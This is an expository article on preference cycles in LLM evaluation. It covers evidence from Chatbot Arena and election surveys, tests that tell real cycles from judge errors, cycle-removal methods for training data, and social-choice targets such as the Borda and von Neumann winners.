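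Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and voters, which can by itself create a cyclic part, and that the site chose which pairs to show. Suppose visitors tested LLM A against B mostly on code and B against C mostly on stories. Scores might then fit the votes perfectly within each type of prompt but fail when the votes are combined. Differences between voters can have the same effect. In the experiment with the tilted bars, as the difference between the bars grew, the log-odds of a correct choice rose six times as steeply for the sharpest participant as for the least sharp. If sharp voters judged some pairs and careless voters judged others, no single set of scores would fit the strengths of their preferences, even if every voter agreed on the ranking.

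*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found a full cycle in an earlier release of Arena data, which had about 33,000 conversations and 20 LLMs. Voters preferred gpt4all-13b-snoozy to RWKV-4-Raven-14B by two votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B to chatglm-6b by 20, and chatglm-6b to gpt4all-13b-snoozy by two. All three were in the weaker half of the 20 LLMs.

The win counts and margins that Lanctot and colleagues published are enough to check all 1,140 triples. Four triples (0.35%) are full cycles. All four include chatglm-6b's two-vote win over gpt4all-13b-snoozy, each with a different third LLM. If one voter who chose chatglm-6b had picked the other answer, the pair would have tied and no full cycle would have remained. Chance alone can easily produce a margin of two, since with only 25 votes on a pair of equally good LLMs, the margin would typically be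 about five. The data are therefore not good evidence of a lasting cycle, although they do not rule one out among LLMs this close in quality.

### Elections

Political scientists have much larger samples. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, analysed surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, 212 of them parliamentary and 41 presidential. The surveys covered more than 424,000 people, who rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking and, for every pair of options, counted how many people preferred each one.

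Barbaro and Kurella found no cycle that prevented one option from beating all the others in 252 of the 253 surveys. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election. To test how much the results depended on who happened to be sampled, they redrew each survey's respondents at random 10,000 times. About three-quarters of the redrawn Peruvian samples had no cycle. When they also weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the 10,000 samples had one. For 232 of the 253 surveys, no redrawn sample had a cycle even without weighting.

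Barbaro and Kurella found five cycles among 8,099 triples of parties or candidates (0.06%), including triples further down the ranking. In four elections, one option still beat all the others, so the cycle below it would not have affected the choice of winner. Because a person who rates options on a scale can't have circular preferences among them, the counts show only how often disagreement between consistent people produces a cycle.

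Disagreement rarely produces cycles in elections because people generally give lower ratings to parties that are further from their own position on the left–right scale, so few of them put a centre party last. In the Dutch survey of 2017, fewer than 20% of voters put the centre-left party D66 last among the three strongest parties, whereas in Condorcet's example each alternative comes last for a third of the voters.

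The Dutch survey also gives an example of close votes that did not produce a cycle. Hard cycles need close preferences, but most sets of close preferences contain no hard cycle. In the survey, D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would have formed if GroenLinks had beaten D66 and nothing else had changed, or if both of the results above had been reversed while D66 still beat GroenLinks. The double reversal is less likely than the narrow margins suggest, because extra VVD supporters could reverse the party's loss to D66 but would also widen its lead over GroenLinks. Only voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third would help reverse both results, and they made up about 5% of the sample.

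Most annotators may agree that a correct LLM response is better than a wrong one, in which case quality gives their rankings a common order, as ideology does for voters. A common order is less likely for prompts about taste or opinion, where one annotator may want brevity, another warmth and a third detail. The rate of cycles in elections is therefore a better guide to factual prompts than to open-ended ones.

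### Why theory predicts more cycles

Some theoretical results make cycles look almost unavoidable. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can match the direction of every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model requires more, because its scores must also reproduce the strength of each preference. Liu and colleagues then calculate how likely a cycle is when every labeller has a consistent ranking drawn at random.

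The smallest case has three responses and three labellers. Each labeller can rank the responses in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. For the majority to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each of these preferences needs at least two votes, or six in all. One labeller can supply at most two of the six, because no ranking contains all three preferences. Each labeller must therefore supply exactly two and reject a different preference from the other labellers. Only the rankings of Condorcet's three voters do this. There are six ways to assign these rankings to three people, and another six for the cycle in the opposite direction. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18 (5.6%).

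The chance of finding a cycle grows with the number of responses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples. Each has a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, so there is a 44% chance that at least one is cyclic, before counting the thousands of other triples. With 300 responses, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of having no cycle falls at least exponentially with the number of responses, for any panel of three or more labellers. They also show that, with three labellers, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

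If all rankings are equally likely, no response is better than any other, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, which allows responses to differ in quality. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeller ranks the responses from best to worst by drawing one at a time from those that remain, each with probability proportional to its weight. A response with twice the weight of another ranks above it two-thirds of the time. As long as all the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

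The theorem concerns the chance of finding at least one cycle, so cycles can still be rare among triples. With equal weights, the rate per triple stays at 1 in 18 however many responses there are, and differences in quality lower it. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance that three labellers produce a cycle is 2.5%, less than half the rate for equal weights.

A more important limitation is that these cycles arise because the panel is small. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random labeller prefers one response to another depends only on their two weights, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the preference matrix of the whole population contains no cycle. If the weights differ, adding labellers makes the cycles disappear. They persist in a large panel only if the responses are equally good, in which case the chance of a cycle among three responses rises to the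 long-established figure of about 8.8%. At that rate, Barbaro and Kurella's 8,099 triples would have contained about 710 cycles instead of five.

The theorem still describes a realistic situation. A developer may sample dozens of similar responses from one LLM and ask three annotators to judge them, and the annotators' majority preferences could easily contain a cycle. The cycle is real if the developer wants to satisfy those three people, but if they are meant to represent a larger public, it may only reflect which annotators were chosen.

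| Source | Whose preferences | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* | 94 students, one at a time | Inconsistent triples, with ties included | 4% on average |
| Lanctot and colleagues | Arena voters combined | Full cycles among triples of LLMs | 4 of 1,140 (0.35%) |
| Xing | Arena voters combined | Share of squared log-odds that scores cannot explain | 4.2%, against 2.5% from noise |
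| Barbaro and Kurella | Survey respondents in each election | Full cycles among triples of parties or candidates | 5 of 8,099 (0.06%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Three labellers with random rankings | Chance of a cycle among three responses | 5.6% in theory |

### What preference datasets leave out

Most of the datasets that developers train on can't be used to measure how often annotators' preferences form cycles. Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a verdict on all three pairs, but these datasets typically contain one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees two answers and votes, so researchers can look for cycles only by combining votes on different prompts. This is why Xing and Lanctot and colleagues compared LLMs rather than individual responses. Averaging over prompts made cycles disappear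 for GPT-4-Turbo, and it may do the same for people.

A larger dataset does not necessarily help. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions, or about four pairs per question, but nearly all of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset's creators inferred them from the scores that users' votes gave each answer. An answer counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Preferences derived from scores can never form a cycle, so a search of this part of the data would find none, even if users' actual preferences were cyclic. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for their LLM judges.

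When annotators rank several responses at once, or rate each one, their answers cover every pair but are forced to be consistent. This data therefore can't be used to measure circular preferences in one person. If several people rank the same responses, their majority preferences can still form a cycle, but that cycle reflects disagreement within the group.

To measure both, several annotators would each have to judge every pair from the same set of responses. If different people judged different pairs, a cycle might appear only because the majorities came from different groups. The dataset could be fairly small. Gupta and Kumar's experiment with LLM judges used 30 articles with eight summaries each, or 840 pairs. Five people judging every pair once on a single criterion would produce 4,200 judgments, less than a third of the votes in Xing's analysis.

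## How can a real cycle be told from an error?

Suppose a judge has compared three pairs once each and preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The next comparison can repeat one of these pairs or test a new one. Repeating the pairs directly tests whether the cycle is in the judge's preferences or only in these three answers, but this can take thousands of judgments when the responses are close. Several methods avoid the repetition by assuming that cycles are errors and deleting part of each one.

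### Repeating a pair or asking a new one

When preferences are weak, seeing a cycle once is almost no evidence that the preferences are really cyclic. For example, three responses might have a true order, A then B then C, and a judge might prefer the better response in each pair 52% of the time. If the judge compares each pair once, the probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.48, or 13%, and the probability of the opposite cycle is 0.48 × 0.48 × 0.52, or 12%. The total is 25%, the same as if the judge tossed a coin for each pair. If the preferences were really cyclic, and the judge followed each one 52% of the time, a cycle would appear 25.1% of the time.

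Judging each pair repeatedly distinguishes a real cycle from an error. Let P be the probability that the majority of judgments on a pair matches the true preference. For three responses, the majorities form a cycle with probability P(1 − P) if the responses have a true order, and 1 − 3P(1 − P) if the cycle is real. As repetition brings P closer to 1, the first probability approaches 0 and the second approaches 1.

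| Judgments per pair | Chance of seeing a cycle if A, B, C is the true order | Chance of seeing a cycle if the cycle is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| 9 | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| 101 | 22.6% | 32.3% |
| 1,001 | 9.2% | 72.4% |
| 3,001 | 1.4% | 95.8% |

The last row takes 9,003 judgments for one triple. With 60–40 preferences, 101 judgments per pair do nearly as well, giving 2% and 94%. The cycles that take the most judgments to verify also matter least, because when preferences are 52–48, whichever of the three responses a developer picks, the judge would choose the one that beats it only 52% of the time.

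The collector does not need to repeat all three comparisons equally often. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle, so it makes sense to start with the pair that has the narrowest margin. If more votes reverse that preference, the other two pairs need no more votes.

This arithmetic assumes that repeated judgments are independent, which isn't always true of an LLM judge. Zarei and colleagues sent identical prompts to their judges three times. Between passes, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their choice of winner on only 2% to 4% of comparisons, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b changed it on 11% to 15%. Yet when the researchers reworded the prompt to allow ties, GPT-4o-mini switched from one summary to the other on 24% of the comparisons where it still chose a winner. Repeating a prompt word for word would mostly confirm GPT-4o-mini's cycles, including those that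 depend on the wording. A repeat is more informative if it also swaps the order of the responses or rephrases the question.

In some settings, repeating a comparison has no value. Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, assumes that each pair has one fixed label, so only questions about new pairs are useful. The goal is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels while asking for as few labels as possible. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, also object to plain repetition, because repeating a comparison treats each pair in isolation. They argue that if A beats B and B beats C, both results are also evidence that A is better than C. This uses judgments efficiently when preferences are transitive, but it can't settle whether they are.

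### Testing for a cyclic part

A test can also pool the evidence from all the pairs instead of examining one triple at a time. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the scores that best explain the votes.
2. Measure the misfit. For each pair, square the difference between the observed preference and the one the scores predict, multiply by the number of comparisons, and add up the results.
3. Simulate new votes from the fitted scores, with the same number on each pair, and measure the misfit again. Do this a few thousand times.
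4. Count how many simulations have a misfit at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% do, scores alone are an unlikely explanation.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the simulation tosses a fair coin for every vote. The log-odds around the loop sum to 1.22 in the real votes, but typically differ from zero by about 0.35 in the simulations. Fewer than one simulation in 1,000 would give a sum as far from zero as the real one. If each pair split 52–48 instead, the sum would be only 0.24, which chance could easily produce.

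Xing applied this kind of test to the Chatbot Arena votes. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) work out the theory for graded comparisons, in which the judge reports how much better one response is. They show how the misfit varies by chance when scores fully explain the comparisons, and that this variation doesn't depend on the scores' values. In their simulations, the new tests detected cyclic structure much more often than Kendall and Smith's 1940 test.

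Their results also help in choosing between repeating an old pair and comparing a new one. If the compared pairs contain no loop, some set of scores fits the observed averages perfectly, so the test cannot detect a cycle. For example, 29 pairs can link 30 responses without forming a loop, and repeating those pairs adds no check. Each further pair adds one check, up to 406 when all 435 pairs are included. A new pair is therefore useful for the test if it closes a triangle, such as A against C when the judge has already compared A with B and B with C.

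Once the triangles are closed, repeated judgments become valuable, because their spread on a single pair shows how much of the misfit is noise. For a large set of responses with equally many comparisons per pair, Singh and Davidov give a formula for the test's power, which implies that a fixed number of judgments gives the test more power when there are fewer responses. Judging every pair of 30 responses ten times takes 4,350 judgments. Spreading the same number over all pairs of 60 responses would roughly halve the signal relative to the noise, if the average cyclic part were the same size.

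A significant misfit still doesn't prove that there is a full cycle, because preferences can have a cyclic part and keep a transitive order. In *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) test the order itself. They check for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time, the judge also prefers A to C at least half the time. When no pair is exactly tied, weak stochastic transitivity fails only if there is a full cycle. They developed the test because the most efficient dueling bandit algorithms rely on some form of transitivity, and nobody had a way to check it while the algorithm was running.

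The test is sequential, so the number of judgments depends on the results so far. It checks whether each pair favours one side or the other, and uses graph theory to do this more efficiently. For example, once the judge has clearly preferred A to both B and C, no result for B against C can complete a cycle among the three, so that pair can stay undecided. When the tester may choose the pairs, the expected number of comparisons is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. That minimum is still high when a possible cycle depends on a pair close to 50–50.

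### Swapping, reasoning and ties

Preventing false cycles is easier than detecting them. The simplest precaution is to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared this with showing each pair in a random order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, using both orders reduced violations of transitivity by 17% to 44%, and the reduction was smallest when the three LLMs being compared were closest in strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations rose slightly, because averaging its opposite verdicts on the two orders created more near-ties, which can count towards a violation.

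Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before judging made it less sensitive to the order of the responses but roughly doubled its full cycles. Xu and colleagues also gave the judge a checklist of questions for each prompt. Without written reasoning, the checklist lowered the number of prompts with cycles from 68 to 64 out of 805 when near-ties counted as ties, and left it at 23 when they did not.

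With reasoning switched on, allowing ties raised the number of violations from 47 to 92. Most of this apparent increase probably comes from ties that the judge could now declare openly rather than from new full cycles, because the number fell from 153 to 144 when Xu and colleagues also treated near-even preferences as ties.

Zarei and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. Their judges assessed summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In one version, the judge first wrote a reflection on each summary by itself, without naming a winner, and then compared the two with the option of calling them equal. Order disagreement is the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the summaries swap places, including from a preference to a tie. Together, the reflections and the "Equal" option reduced it by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and prompt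 layout.

For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries before the article, order disagreement was 82% with neither measure, 61% with the "Equal" option alone, 63% with reflection alone and 36% with both. The judge wrote its reflections before seeing the summaries side by side, and Zarei and colleagues reused them in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning was not produced this way, and the difference may matter.

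The two results on ties can both hold because one counts triples and the other counts pairs. Suppose the judge can detect that A is better than C, but not the smaller differences between A and B and between B and C. If it has to pick a winner, it may choose by position in the two close pairs, so its verdict on each changes when the order is swapped. If ties are allowed, it can call A equal to B and B equal to C in both orders, and still prefer A to C. Order disagreement falls from two pairs to none, but the triple now has one of the tie patterns that Xu and colleagues count as violations.

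The way cycles are counted can also make ties appear to prevent them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ignore tied pairs when they search for full cycles, so a judge that declares more ties has fewer opportunities to produce one. Among the prompts they tried with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the most accurate (85.7%) produced cycles in 6.7% of sets of four responses, while the least accurate (76.8%) produced them in 2.3%. They attribute this to the more cautious prompts producing more ties.

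When Zarei and colleagues asked for one overall preference without reflection, adding the "Equal" option increased order disagreement in six of the eight combinations, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order but not in the other. Combining the option with reflection improved consistency, but judges named a consistent winner on only 9% to 29% of pairs, compared with 37% to 73% with reflection and no "Equal" option. They called 51% to 67% of pairs equal in both orders. A stable tie can be a reason to stop spending money on a pair, but it doesn't identify the better response. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether the more consistent verdicts agreed better with people's.

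### Removing cycles from the data

Other methods accept all the judgments and remove the cycles afterwards. They usually represent the judgments as a graph, with an arrow for each preference, and look for a ranking that contradicts as few arrows as possible. Finding the best ranking is very slow for large graphs, so most of these methods use a fast approximation.

ELSPR, Yu and colleagues' method, cleans the data used to train a judge. Within each group of responses linked by preference cycles, it ranks the responses by their number of wins and discards the verdicts that contradict the ranking. About 80% of the data remains. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.5% on the paper's broad measure of non-transitivity when trained on a larger judge's cleaned verdicts, down from 64.3% with the uncleaned ones. Removing a random 20% of the data had no such effect. Although the judge trained on cleaned data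 was much more consistent, it agreed with human judgments only slightly more often (67.1%, up from 66.5%).

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, merge several judges' preferences into one graph, then remove all cycles by deleting arrows with as little total weight as possible. The method is called PGED in the published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026). In one experiment, three small LLMs chose among ten answers that Qwen2-72B had written to each question. The chosen answers scored an average of 53.7 across five benchmarks when the judges voted, 54.9 with the merged graph and 56.1 after the deletions.

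PGED is guaranteed to recover the true order with high probability, given enough judges. The proof assumes that a true order without cycles exists, and that each judge independently gets each preference right more than half the time. The first assumption suits much of the experiment, because the benchmarks include mathematics and programming problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. The second assumption fails if the judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

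Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea during reinforcement learning. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), has a judge compare every pair in a small set of responses, deletes the arrows that contradict an approximate best ranking, and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They also assume a true ranking and independent errors. Suppose the judge gets each comparison right with probability p, but wrongly prefers the sixth-best response to the best. Each of the four responses in between then forms a cycle with that error if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². At p = 0.85, that makes about 2.9 cycles on average. A correct arrow can belong to a cycle only if there is an error elsewhere in the cycle, so the arrows in the most cycles are the most likely to be errors.

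Qwen3-14B scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained with TCR, and 51.6 when trained on unfiltered win rates. Both scores are averages of five runs, and the difference is about two standard errors. HodgeRank, which keeps the score part of the preferences and drops the cyclic part, reached 52.5. The gain from TCR came from coding, where the score rose from 49.0 to 53.2. On creative writing, where real conflicts between criteria seem more likely, the score fell from 58.8 to 58.3.

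Reversing the suspect arrows instead of deleting them gave 51.0. Liu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that cycles come from random uncertainty, but the result would also fit a real cycle. Reversing a near-even preference only replaces one false certainty with another, while every reversal in a real cycle makes a true preference false.

Gupta and Kumar found no consistent benefit from repair. They reversed as few arrows as possible to remove the cycles, then checked how well the resulting rankings of eight summarization systems agreed with human rankings. Compared with ranking by win rate, agreement rose for Llama-3.1-70B, fell for GPT-4o-mini and stayed the same for the other two judges. Both changes were only as large as swapping one pair of systems would produce. Gupta and Kumar think the judges produced too few cycles for repair to change much. Mistral-Small-3.1 produced the most,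 but its rankings hardly agreed with human rankings before or after repair. Gupta and Kumar suggest using cycles to find the articles that a person should check.

### When the cycle is real

All these repairs are reasonable if the deleted preference was a mistake, but if the cycle is real, they can choose the winner arbitrarily. In the cycle formed by Condorcet's three voters, deleting the preference for C over A makes A the winner, deleting A over B makes B the winner, and deleting B over C makes C the winner. The three preferences have equal weight, so a rule that removes the least weight doesn't determine which one to delete, and the winner may depend on the order in which the program lists the responses. The cleaned data then shows a clear ranking and no longer records that a majority preferred another response to the winner.

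More votes would not help, because the cycle accurately describes the group's preferences. A reward model would not help either, because it cannot match cyclic preferences, as Liu and colleagues proved in their work on panels of labellers. When the margins are unequal, deleting the weakest preference is at least a definite rule. But it is a rule for choosing a winner, and a developer who uses it to remove noise has chosen that rule without considering other ways to pick a winner.

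Instead of deleting the cyclic part, Singh and Davidov propose estimating it along with the scores, using as few elementary three-way cycles as possible. This keeps the information that the judge prefers C to A even though A has the higher score, and it can improve predictions of future comparisons.

A developer who wants to delete preferences can first test them by repeating the comparisons. If a cycle is as strong as the one among Condorcet's voters, about 30 judgments per pair, each from a randomly drawn voter, would reveal it more than 90% of the time. If the weakest preference is still unclear after a reasonable number of repeats, recording it as a tie is more accurate than deleting it as an error.

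## Which response is best when none beats all the others?

Deleting a preference from a real cycle amounts to choosing a winner, so a developer may as well choose by a stated rule. When no response beats all the others, a developer can still use the Copeland, Borda or von Neumann winner, but these can differ. In the example below, A is the Copeland winner, D is the Borda winner, and the von Neumann winner is an even mix of A, B and C. Removing a weak response or adding copies of a response can change the Copeland and Borda winners, but the von Neumann mix stays essentially the same.

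### One matrix, four definitions

The table shows an invented preference matrix for five responses. Each percentage is the probability that the judge prefers the response in the row to the one in the column. One response *beats* another if this probability is above 50%.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 40% | 51% | 55% | 3 | 51.5% |
| B | 40% | – | 60% | 49% | 55% | 2 | 51% |
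| C | 60% | 40% | – | 60% | 48% | 2 | 52% |
| D | 49% | 51% | 40% | – | 95% | 2 | 58.75% |
| E | 45% | 45% | 52% | 5% | – | 1 | 36.75% |
| One third each of A, B and C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 53.3% | 52.7% | | |

This matrix could come from a judge who applies different criteria to different pairs, but not from a group of annotators who each have a consistent ranking. The probabilities of D over E, E over C and C over D sum to 2.07, and the sum can be at most 2 when every ranking is consistent.

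A *Condorcet winner* is a response i with q(i,j) above one half for every other response j. No response qualifies here, because B, D and E lose to A, A loses to C, and C loses to B.

The *Copeland winner* is the response with the most wins, which is A with three. The size of a win makes no difference, so A's 51% against D counts as much as D's 95% against E. A is the Copeland winner even though the judge prefers C to A 60% of the time. Dudík and colleagues consider it a weakness of the definition that a Copeland winner can lose to a response that isn't a Copeland winner.

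The *Borda winner* has the highest average probability of being preferred to the other responses. With K responses, the average for response i is

[sum of q(i,j) over all j other than i] / (K − 1).

D has the highest average, 58.75%, even though it loses to both A and C. It leads because the judge preferred it to E 95% of the time. If the judge preferred D to E only 60% of the time, D's average would fall to 50% and C would be the Borda winner.

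The Borda winner can also differ from the Condorcet winner, when there is one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank three responses X, Y, Z and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because three of the five labellers prefer it to each of the others. But X is the Borda winner because all five prefer it to Y and two prefer it to Z, which gives it an average of 70% against 60% for Z.

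The *von Neumann winner* is a set of weights p(i), adding up to one, such that

[sum of p(i) × q(i,j) over all i] ≥ 1/2 for every response j.

To use it, a developer draws a response at random according to the weights. The last row of the table shows that a mix of one third each of A, B and C meets the condition. Against D, for example, this mix is preferred (51 + 49 + 60)/3 = 53.3% of the time. No other mix of the five responses qualifies, because any mix that included D or E would lose to this one, and any mix of only A, B and C with unequal weights would lose to one of those three responses.

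Researchers have discovered this solution several times. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984 as a *maximal lottery*, and Dudík and colleagues named it the "von Neumann winner" in 2015. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin adopted it as the goal of learning from human feedback when no reward function can explain the preferences.

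### Why an unbeaten mix always exists

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that a von Neumann winner exists. The theorem applies to a game in which two players each choose a response, or a random mix of responses, without knowing the other's choice. A judge then compares one response from each player. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers their response, minus one half, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

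Let v be the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. By the minimax theorem, v is also the lowest limit that the second player can put on the first player's average payoff. But both players have the same options, so the highest average payoff that the second can guarantee is also v, which makes that limit −v. Therefore v = −v, so v is zero. This means some mix of responses guarantees an average payoff of at least zero, so the judge prefers it to any single response at least half the time.

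This argument works for every preference matrix, however cyclic, because it relies only on q(j,i) being 1 − q(i,j). The first player does have to choose at random, because if they always chose the same response, the second could choose one that beats it. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the weights efficiently.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the von Neumann winner is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. A single response can be the von Neumann winner only if the judge prefers it to every other response at least half the time, which, without ties, makes it the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats any mix that includes another response, so no such mix can be the von Neumann winner. The von Neumann winner also can't be a mix of exactly two responses, because the better of the two would beat the mix.

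A cycle doesn't always lead to a mix. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth gets all the weight because it beats each of them 51% to 53% of the time.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a matrix can have several von Neumann winners only if there is a tie or a similar coincidence. When an odd number of annotators each rank all the responses without ties, there is only one winner, and it gives positive probability to an odd number of responses, according to *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018).

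### The weights in a three-way cycle

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the weight of each response is proportional to the gap of the pair that excludes it:

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = gap of B over C : gap of C over A : gap of A over B.

The rule holds because the mix has to break even against each of the three responses. Against A, B loses by the gap of A over B, and C wins by the gap of C over A. The loss and the win cancel if p(B) times the gap of A over B equals p(C) times the gap of C over A. Repeating the calculation against B and C gives the full rule. In the five-response matrix, all three gaps are ten points, so the weights are equal.

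Brandl and colleagues give an example with unequal margins. Five voters prefer A to B by three votes to two, B to C by four to one, and C to A by three to two. The margins are one, three and one, so A gets three-fifths of the weight and B and C get one-fifth each. B has the largest win, but it benefits A because it is over C, the only response that beats A.

They also consider a version that counts only which response wins each pair. It would give each of the three responses one-third in this example, and it gives the same mix as the ordinary version in the five-response matrix. But Brandl and colleagues prove that ignoring the margins can produce a mix when every voter would prefer a different one, which never happens with the version that uses the margins.

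Under this rule, improving a response can lower its weight in the mix, so the weight is not a measure of quality. Suppose A improves, so that the judge prefers it to B 70% of the time instead of 60%. A's weight then falls from a third to a quarter, while C's rises to a half. The mix needs more of C because it must win at least half the time against someone who always chooses A, and B has become worse at that. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, point out that a three-way cycle is enough to show this effect.

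### What happens when a response is added or removed

A developer rarely compares every possible response to a prompt, so the winner should not depend too much on which responses happen to be in the pool. The next table shows how two seemingly irrelevant changes affect the five-response example.

| Target | Original five | Without E | With two extra copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | None | None |
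| Copeland winner | A | A and C tie | B |
| Borda winner | D | C | B |
| von Neumann winner | One third each of A, B and C | The same | One third A, one third B, one third shared by the copies of C |

E has only one narrow win and is not the winner under any target. Yet removing it makes C the Borda winner, with an average of 53.3%. D's average drops to 46.7%, which moves it from first place to last even though its results against A, B and C stay the same. Removing E also affects the Copeland winner, because A loses one of its three wins and C loses none.

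Removing a response that has no weight in the von Neumann winner doesn't disqualify that mix, because the mix is still preferred at least half the time to each remaining response. Adding a response that the mix beats doesn't disqualify it either.

Adding a response that beats the mix changes the mix, and can even increase another response's weight. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) illustrates this with a profile like that of Condorcet's three voters. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, so A gets all the weight when those are the only options. Adding C creates a cycle, and each option gets a third of the weight. B's share rises from zero even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

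Lanctot and colleagues nevertheless list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the properties of maximal lotteries. The two results are compatible because the preference between two mixes depends only on the responses in them. Adding C does not change how A compares with B, but it adds a choice that beats A.

### Copies and near-copies

Suppose the pool gains two exact copies of C. They tie with C and with each other, and have the same results as C against every other response. B now beats four responses, E and the three versions of C, while A still beats three. B also becomes the Borda winner, with an average of 54% to D's 52.5%. The von Neumann winner still gives A and B a third each, and the three versions of C share the remaining third.

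In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) distinguish two properties that concern groups of responses whose members all compare identically with every response outside the group. A rule has *cloning-consistency* if the size of such a group does not affect the weights of the other responses. It has *composition-consistency* if the members also divide the group's weight as if they were competing only with each other. The von Neumann winner has both properties, so if the judge even slightly prefers one version of C to the other two, that version gets the group's entire one-third of the weight.

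A third property, *population-consistency*, requires that if two groups of annotators would each accept the same choice, the two groups combined must accept it too. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild technical conditions, the von Neumann winner is the only rule with both population-consistency and composition-consistency. They also prove that no deterministic rule can have both population-consistency and cloning-consistency. The Borda winner, for example, is population-consistent but not cloning-consistent.

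Choosing the favourite response of a randomly drawn annotator satisfies population-consistency and cloning-consistency. But as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) points out, it is not composition-consistent, because how it divides weight among copies can depend on which annotators like the copies as a group.

These properties matter when an LLM writes the candidates, because its samples often resemble each other. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that exact repeats are unlikely, but two responses may differ only in a synonym or a slight change of grammar. A program can merge exact copies before counting, but near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as one.

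Suppose an LLM wrote 20 versions of C and one each of A, B, D and E. If the versions of C were interchangeable, B would have 21 wins and E would have 20, while A would still have three. E would come second by Copeland's count, even though the judge prefers A, B and D to E. The ranking would depend on how often the LLM writes C as well as on what the judge prefers.

Real near-copies will not have exactly the same preference probabilities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding problem on leaderboards, where a developer can enter many variants of one LLM. It proves that adding variants that do no better than the original against any opponent does not change the other LLMs' weights.

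Adding a better variant of a response changes the weights, though a small improvement may change them only a little. Suppose the pool gains a version of C that does one percentage point better than C against A and B, and beats C 51% of the time. The new version replaces C in the mix and gets a third of the weight. A's share falls to 30% and B's rises to 37%.

The weights can jump more when a pair is nearly tied. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three LLMs and two groups of users. English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3 and Model 1 to Model 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish speakers have the same preferences for the first two pairs but prefer Model 3 to Model 1 80% of the time. If 51% of the users speak English, Model 1 beats both others and gets all the weight. If only 49% do, the combined preferences form a cycle, and the weights are about 49.5% for Model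 1, 1% for Model 2 and 49.5% for Model 3.

A change of two percentage points in the population thus halves Model 1's share. This has little practical effect on average preference, because users are almost evenly divided between Models 1 and 3. Always choosing Model 1 in the second case would lose to Model 3 only 50.6% of the time. But the change in share matters a lot to a Spanish speaker, who strongly prefers Model 3.

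### The Smith set and how often the targets disagree

The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Otherwise the Smith set contains several responses, and another rule is needed to choose among them.

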